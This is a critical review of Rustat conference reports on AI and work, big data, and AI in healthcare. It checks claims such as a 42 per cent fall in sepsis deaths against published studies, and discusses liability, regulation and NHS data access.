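Research on recent AI has found small effects overall but a worrying one among young people. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found no significant effect on pay or hours, even though the workers were in eleven occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, such as accountancy and software development.

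In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but some signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

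These findings are compatible, because a company can stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anybody, and a graduate it would have hired may take a different job or stay at university. It is harder to be sure that AI is the cause, since higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring in technology companies also reduced recruitment. The studies mostly cover the period when people used AI as a chatbot. Systems that carry out long tasks on their own have improved greatly since then, so the small effects up to 2025 are a poor guide to the next few years.

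Pachidi had anticipated this problem in 2018, when she asked how professions would train their future experts if AI took over the routine work from which beginners learn. The series returned to the question that September. *Reconfiguring Careers* (Vass and Steele, 2018), the report of the Rustat conference on careers, asks in an infographic how organisations can develop leaders when automation is removing the bottom rungs of the career ladder.

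### KPMG and Harvey Nash

KPMG and Harvey Nash sponsored the Future of Work report and wrote its commentaries, and Rustat Conferences credited the collaboration with making the report possible. Both companies had something to sell to its readers. Harvey Nash recruited technology staff, and KPMG advised companies on automation. KPMG's *Embracing the cognitive era* (2016) promised that the technology would make "every employee an innovator". *Employees* opens by asking whether readers are ready for a world in which robots do three out of ten corporate jobs, and later suggests how to start a pilot project.

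KPMG's papers present automation as coming quickly and as likely to turn out well for employees. A consultancy benefits if executives believe both. The year after the first *Rise of the humans* paper, KPMG reported that significantly more organisations were asking for advice on the subject.

There is still a good case for such backing. The sponsors knew things that academics could not easily find out, such as which tasks clients were automating and what went wrong. They also had access to senior managers, whom they questioned for Harvey Nash / KPMG's *CIO Survey 2016* (2016), which covered people who run companies' computer systems. Without the sponsors' money there might have been no report. The college named them openly, and *Rise of the humans* lists its sources, so anyone can trace its figures.

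Naming a sponsor lets readers allow for its interests, but it doesn't correct errors in arithmetic. The impossible American figure looks more like careless copying than an attempt to mislead, and someone with no connection to KPMG could have quickly caught it by checking the arithmetic. Mixed funding might also have helped. The RSA, a London charity that promotes social change, set up a Future Work Centre with support from a law firm, a grant-making foundation, Google's charitable arm and one of the RSA's own fellows. No single company supplied both the money and the expertise. Public funding is another option, and the *Future of Work Strategic Think Piece Report* (2018) urged the Economic and Social Research Council, which funds British social science, to encourage research across disciplines and new methods of collecting data.

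The members thanked in Vass and Steele's 2018 report include Harvey Nash but not KPMG. KPMG has continued to work with the University of Cambridge in other ways. The university's *AI and the future of work*, an article from their partnership, presents the views of three Cambridge experts and KPMG UK's head of AI.

The conference report seems to have had little influence outside the college. Its clearest citation is in the series' own careers report, which links to it when discussing people who build second careers alongside their main jobs. The Cambridge Judge Business School article also divides AI into embodied kinds, such as automated warehouses, and disembodied kinds, such as the algorithms in smartphones, but it does not mention the conference.

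## The conferences on big data in 2015 and on AI in healthcare in 2019

The Big Data conference of 30 September 2015 took place eight months before the one on superintelligence, and its speakers said little about AI. They discussed who may collect information about people and what they may do with it. Hospitals and technology companies were still arguing about these questions when the college held its conference on AI in healthcare in January 2019.

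### Big data in 2015

*Big Data Conference Report* (Keren, 2015) lists 54 participants. Cambridge academics met staff from Facebook, Vodafone, British Gas, the insurer AXA and the government's culture department. The report quotes many speakers by name, although they could remove their names from a draft before publication.

The clearest disagreement was about government data. Anna Vignoles, a professor of education, used anonymised records of people's schooling and earnings to find out which skills employers lacked. She wanted a publicly agreed framework for such research, so that researchers would not have to settle the ethics again for each project. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist, saw no difference between the education department's use of people's data and Facebook's. David Erdos, a lawyer, replied that the purpose mattered, and that this research served the public without affecting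 identifiable individuals.

A survey presented by the psychologist David Stillwell suggests that the public would side with Erdos. Of the respondents, 84 per cent were comfortable with their data being used to improve healthcare, but only 34 per cent with it being used to predict whether they would default on a loan.

Richard Mortier, another computer scientist, proposed a "databox", a private device that would show people who was requesting their data and give them some control over it. Julian Huppert, a former MP, pointed out that society sometimes consents on people's behalf, for example when doctors share health records to stop an epidemic. Keren concluded that the law was unclear and needed modernising. The participants did not agree on who owns data that two parties create together, such as the record of a purchase in a shop.

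Crowcroft also warned that health service staff, for ethical reasons, were avoiding beneficial uses of data, while private companies used the same data to set insurance prices.

### The 2019 conference and its report

The healthcare conference met on 31 January 2019, with participants from universities, industry, government and the National Health Service (NHS). Its four sessions covered the current state of the technology, the coming decades, the workforce, and trust. Sarah Steele and Huppert, who by then directed the Intellectual Forum, wrote up the discussion in Jesus College's *Rustat Report on Artificial Intelligence, Big Data and Healthcare*.

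Unlike Keren, they do not name the speakers, and neither does the food and farming report of 2020. They link to a separate list of attendees, which is now hard to find. Anonymity was not unusual for an expert meeting, but the attendees could have been easier to identify. The Academy of Medical Sciences held a roundtable on AI and health two weeks earlier and appended the attendee list to its report.

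Two of the report's boldest claims are that machine learning can produce faster and more accurate diagnoses than any clinician, and that robots using AI can perform complex surgery swiftly and reliably. Both appear almost word for word in the announcement of the meeting, Jesus College, Cambridge's *Rustat Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Big Data and Healthcare*, and did not come from the discussion. The participants were more cautious. An industry leader told them that AI had so far produced limited clinical results, and they were generally sceptical about fully autonomous surgical robots.

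### Hype and the five real AI companies

Participants repeatedly complained that people confused AI with big data, ordinary statistics or anything digital. One expert cited an investigation of 174 self-described AI companies. Only five were "actually doing AI", and the rest were doing basic statistical analysis.

Steele and Huppert do not name the investigation, and its result depends heavily on the definition of AI. Logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of an outcome, appears in textbooks on both statistics and machine learning, so a company that used it might or might not count as an AI company. In the same year, the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found evidence of AI in about 60 per cent. Exaggeration was clearly common, but 3 per cent is probably too low for the industry as a whole.

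The participants thought companies exaggerated to attract money. One mentioned a study in which start-ups had more success with investors if they talked about AI more often. The participants also thought the exaggeration hurt genuine innovators and made people trust digital healthcare less.

### Did sepsis alerts reduce deaths by 42 per cent?

Steele and Huppert report one case in which deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fell by 42 per cent after hospitals used big data to alert "front door staff" to the signs.

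The figure probably came from Cambridge's own hospitals. Clinical Services Journal's *Sepsis success highlights Trust’s digital strengths* reports a 42 per cent reduction in sepsis mortality at Cambridge University Hospitals and credits electronic alerts that staff had built into the patient record system. According to Cambridge Network's *Epic alert exposes ‘silent killer’*, the system warned staff of possible sepsis when a patient's observations met certain criteria, then guided them through tests and recommended antibiotic doses. The proportion of sepsis patients in the emergency department who received antibiotics on time rose by 70 per cent.

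Faster treatment could plausibly save lives, but the alerts may not have caused all of the fall in deaths. The journal gives no patient numbers, dates or comparison group for the fall, and hospitals were improving sepsis care in other ways at the time, partly because the NHS paid them to screen for sepsis.

Changes in record-keeping can also lower the recorded death rate. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis, 20 of them fatal. An alert then makes doctors notice and record 50 milder cases, two of them fatal. The death rate drops from 20 per cent to under 15 per cent, though nobody has been saved. This is a real danger with sepsis. In *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (2026), Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues found that recorded sepsis jumped in spring 2017 in all the hospital groups they studied, and thought a real increase was unlikely.

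They avoided the problem by following all 607,980 patients in three NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) who had a bacterial infection that could lead to sepsis. They compared deaths before and after each trust introduced a screening tool, adjusting for existing trends, patients' age and other illnesses, and time of admission. They also looked at patients with bleeding in the upper gut, whom a sepsis tool should not help, and found no similar fall in deaths.

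Deaths were lower in all three trusts after the change, but with these adjustments the overall fall was statistically significant in only one. The odds of death there fell by 14 per cent according to the study's text, or 17 per cent according to its results table. In the other two trusts, the tools seemed to help older patients but not younger ones.

An earlier study of more than 21,000 hospital stays at Imperial College Healthcare was more encouraging. According to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Digital sepsis monitoring system helps save lives and improves care* (2019), patients who triggered an active alert had 24 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital than patients receiving usual care. Alerts therefore probably save lives in some hospitals, but these studies give no reason to expect a 42 per cent reduction from alerts alone.

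Unadjusted claims continued after the conference. That August, NHS England's *Hundreds of lives saved through new tech to spot sepsis* (2019) promoted the alerts used at three leading hospitals. Honeyford and colleagues cite it as an example of claims that nobody had peer reviewed or adjusted for trends and differences between patients.

The example also illustrates the confusion over terms that the participants had complained about. The Cambridge alert was the conference's best example of big data, but it compared observations with set criteria, which made it closer to an automated checklist. Honeyford and colleagues surveyed English hospitals and found that most sepsis alerts worked similarly, using simple rules taken from paper forms. They found no evidence that the hospitals used algorithms that had learned from patient data.

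### GPs' diagnoses and their missing data

The other success the report described was a system that prompted GPs with questions to ask. One expert said it had improved the accuracy of their diagnoses by 8 per cent. This matches a study by Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, in which 34 GPs saw 12 actors playing patients, six with their usual software and six with a system that listed possible diagnoses as soon as the GP entered the patient's complaint.

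The GPs were right 49.5 per cent of the time without the list and 58.3 per cent with it, and consultations did not become significantly longer. This is a good result from a careful experiment, but the prototype covered only chest pain, abdominal pain and breathlessness. The experiment also could not show what would happen in a real surgery, where most patients have less serious conditions.

"Big data" is again a poor description, because the researchers did not have good enough clinical data to generate the lists. Two academic GPs wrote them instead, and the team added suggestions from two commercial programs.

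One reason for the lack of good data is that GPs record little of what patients tell them. According to the conference report, an unpublished study had found that roughly 90 per cent of GP data was missing, and that the rest was often biased towards the diagnosis the GP had chosen. This may be *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* (Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney, 2021), which was published two years later and used the notes from the same 34 GPs. If so, a single participant could have supplied both claims.

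The paper does not give a figure of 90 per cent, but its results help explain it. Each actor had between 34 and 56 pieces of information to give. Using their usual software, the GPs noted about 12 items on average and entered only two of them as codes, the standard terms that computers can analyse. About 95 per cent of the available information was missing from the codes, and roughly two-thirds to four-fifths was missing from the codes and free text combined.

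What the GPs left out matters a great deal to anyone training a diagnostic system, though much of it may have made no difference to the patient. About 70 per cent of what they wrote down related to their eventual diagnosis. If GPs record a cough mainly when they have already decided that a patient has a chest infection, a system trained on their notes will overestimate how strongly a cough indicates one.

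*Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care*, a more recent study, found that GP records still lack some information about patients' wider circumstances. It suggests that GPs may record some of the missing information in free text, which researchers cannot see.

### What anonymous claims can establish

These figures can be traced because they resemble published results. Most of the others rest only on the word of an anonymous expert. Doctors supposedly spend 70 to 80 per cent of their time on non-clinical tasks, but the report does not define them. The figure is much less surprising if these tasks include writing patients' notes than if they include only rotas and bookings.

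Small errors are also hard to correct without a source. The report says cheap steroids took 35 years to get from tests in sheep to use in the NHS as "a life-saving treatment for women". This sounds like the history of steroids given before premature birth, in which case most of the lives saved were babies', but the report gives no name or reference to confirm it.

Clinicians' complaints about their own data are worth knowing, even if the exact percentage is wrong. But Steele and Huppert often write that "our experts" thought something, without saying how many agreed or who objected. No later paper or policy document appears to cite the report.

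### Rotas before robots

The second session was about the coming decades. Participants spent much of it discussing administration, because some argued strongly that the NHS's greatest needs for AI were not directly clinical. Software could write staff rotas, arrange follow-up appointments and book patients' transport. The software would free doctors' time, and its mistakes would usually do less harm than a wrong diagnosis. A hospital could also measure the results quickly by counting missed appointments or hours spent on rotas.

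Another suggestion was to use methods from companies such as Amazon to predict how much blood plasma each hospital would need. According to the report, plasma's short life leads to waste. But frozen plasma keeps for years, although once thawed it lasts a few days at most. The argument applies better to platelets, the blood cells that help clotting, which hospitals have to use within about a week.

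Surgical robots could also collect new data, such as how hard a surgeon presses and at what angle. Participants thought this data could be useful in training but worried that surgeons would feel constantly watched. They also discussed trials in which software analysed clinicians' body language and speech and gave them feedback on empathy and on racial or gender bias. The report presents this as a way to reduce health inequalities. It does not discuss whether the software might misread some groups of people, although the announcement had listed the risk of entrenching existing biases as a question for the day.

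One warning concerned elderly people who received a voice assistant, based on Amazon's Alexa, so that they could call for help if they fell. According to the report, which gives no source or figures, falls then increased. The explanation at the conference was that people took risks they would otherwise have avoided, which is possible, since people are sometimes less careful when they feel protected. But people may also have used the device to report falls they would once have told nobody about, so recorded falls could have risen even if nobody fell more often. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a measure that did not depend on the device, such as hospital admissions for broken hips.

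### Doctors and their new assistants

In the third session, participants discussed a possible shortage of 250,000 NHS staff by 2030, a projection for England that three health think tanks had published in November 2018. Clinicians wanted technology to support rather than replace them, and some hoped it would return "some of the joy of being a medic".

One expert described an American health system that had lengthened appointments for people over 65 from 20 to 40 minutes. Emergency admissions fell and doctors became easier to recruit. The suggestion was that AI could make similar changes possible in Britain by taking over routine work. However, a health service with long waiting lists might use the saved time to see more patients rather than to lengthen appointments.

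Participants also warned about alert fatigue, in which software interrupts people so often that they stop reading its warnings. Later evidence supports this concern. Honeyford and colleagues interviewed 22 health professionals about sepsis alerts and found that hospitals used the alerts best when they were few and unobtrusive. Junior staff said the alerts gave them confidence to investigate and call a senior colleague. Experienced staff and those in intensive care found the alerts less useful, partly because they were already watching their patients closely.

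### Who is liable for bad advice?

The participants asked whether a doctor would be liable for following an AI system's advice to send a patient home if the patient then died. They also asked what would happen to a doctor who rejected advice that turned out to be right, and whether the programmer or the supplier of the data could be liable. They did not resolve the question of liability.

Under existing English law, a patient injured by negligence in an NHS hospital can normally sue the trust, which is responsible for its staff. To decide whether a doctor was negligent, the court asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. A doctor who follows strange advice from an AI system may struggle to defend the decision while few others use the system, but ignoring it may become harder to defend if most doctors come to rely on it.

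It is less clear when a trust could recover its money from the manufacturer. Polygeia's *Advancing AI in the NHS* (2018) had already distinguished the duties of health professionals from those of institutions and manufacturers. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind, and it does not clearly cover software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

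In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. In its call for evidence that December, the commission asked how responsibility should be divided among regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals. The Rustat participants had left much the same question open almost seven years earlier.

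### Trust and the case for new rules

The last session used the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between trust, which is how people feel about an organisation, and trustworthiness, which is how far they ought to trust it. An advertising campaign can increase trust without making the organisation more trustworthy. People can also distrust an organisation that deserves more trust.

The participants thought that the British public trusted doctors much more than technology companies. Some said this trust rested on too simple an idea, that public servants are virtuous and businesses want only profit. A recent case supported them, because a public body was at fault. In 2017 the Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test an app. Huppert knew the subject well from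 chairing the panel of independent reviewers that DeepMind appointed for its health work.

One proposal was to rely less on relationships and more on proof, which hospitals have been slow to provide. When Honeyford and colleagues used freedom of information requests to ask hospital trusts about their sepsis alerts, four refused to describe the algorithm and five gave too little detail to identify it. The researchers want a public register of the alerts in use. This would help outsiders compare the alerts, but hospitals would also have to publish results to show whether they worked.

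The government had recently issued a code of conduct with ten principles for companies and others working on data-driven health technology. Participants agreed that developers should consider ethics from the start of a project, but disagreed about what else should be done. Some thought the law needed updating, while others thought regulators only had to apply existing rules properly. They also debated whether a higher standard should be legally binding or ethical and unenforceable. Several regulators already worked in the area, and another could have made it harder to know who was in charge.

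The case for relying on existing law is strongest for compensation, because courts can apply the principles of negligence to new tools. It is weaker for deciding which products hospitals may use, because courts act after someone has been hurt. Honeyford and colleagues write that English hospitals, like American ones, can easily adopt algorithms without detailed knowledge of how they perform in practice. They add that the MHRA now recommends scrutinising medical software in proportion to its risk.

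### Sandboxes

For the grey areas, the participants suggested a regulatory sandbox, in which developers test a product and work through the rules with the regulator. A company can then ask difficult questions before it has broken a rule, and the regulator learns about the technology early. But a regulator who has helped to develop a product may find it harder to reject.

Britain has since tried the idea through the AI Airlock, which the MHRA launched in 2024 for medical devices that use AI. In October 2025 the MHRA announced a second group of seven products, including software that takes clinical notes. Companies in the Airlock work with the regulator and the NHS on problems such as detecting invented statements in a system's output, but taking part does not give them approval to sell their products.

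### Data trusts and NHS records

Developers also needed data, which the NHS kept in many separate computer systems. By one estimate at the conference, collecting and cleaning data took about 70 per cent of the time spent on an AI project. Some participants suggested data trusts, in which independent trustees would manage data on behalf of the people it describes. The attraction is that the trustees would owe a duty to those people rather than to a hospital or a company. But nobody at the conference was clear about how such a trust would work. Its trustees would have to decide, for example, whether a company could profit from a diagnostic tool it had trained on patients' records.

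The NHS has mostly used secure data environments instead, where approved researchers analyse records without taking them away. Honeyford and colleagues used these for their sepsis study, but they still had to negotiate agreements between trusts and settle on common definitions. They also found that hospitals seemed to use ethnicity codes such as "not stated" differently. More than a fifth of the trusts in their survey had patient record systems from more than one supplier.

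In April 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service, which is meant to give researchers a single point of access to NHS data. Researchers should no longer have to negotiate with each hospital separately, but the data will still lack any symptoms that GPs did not record.
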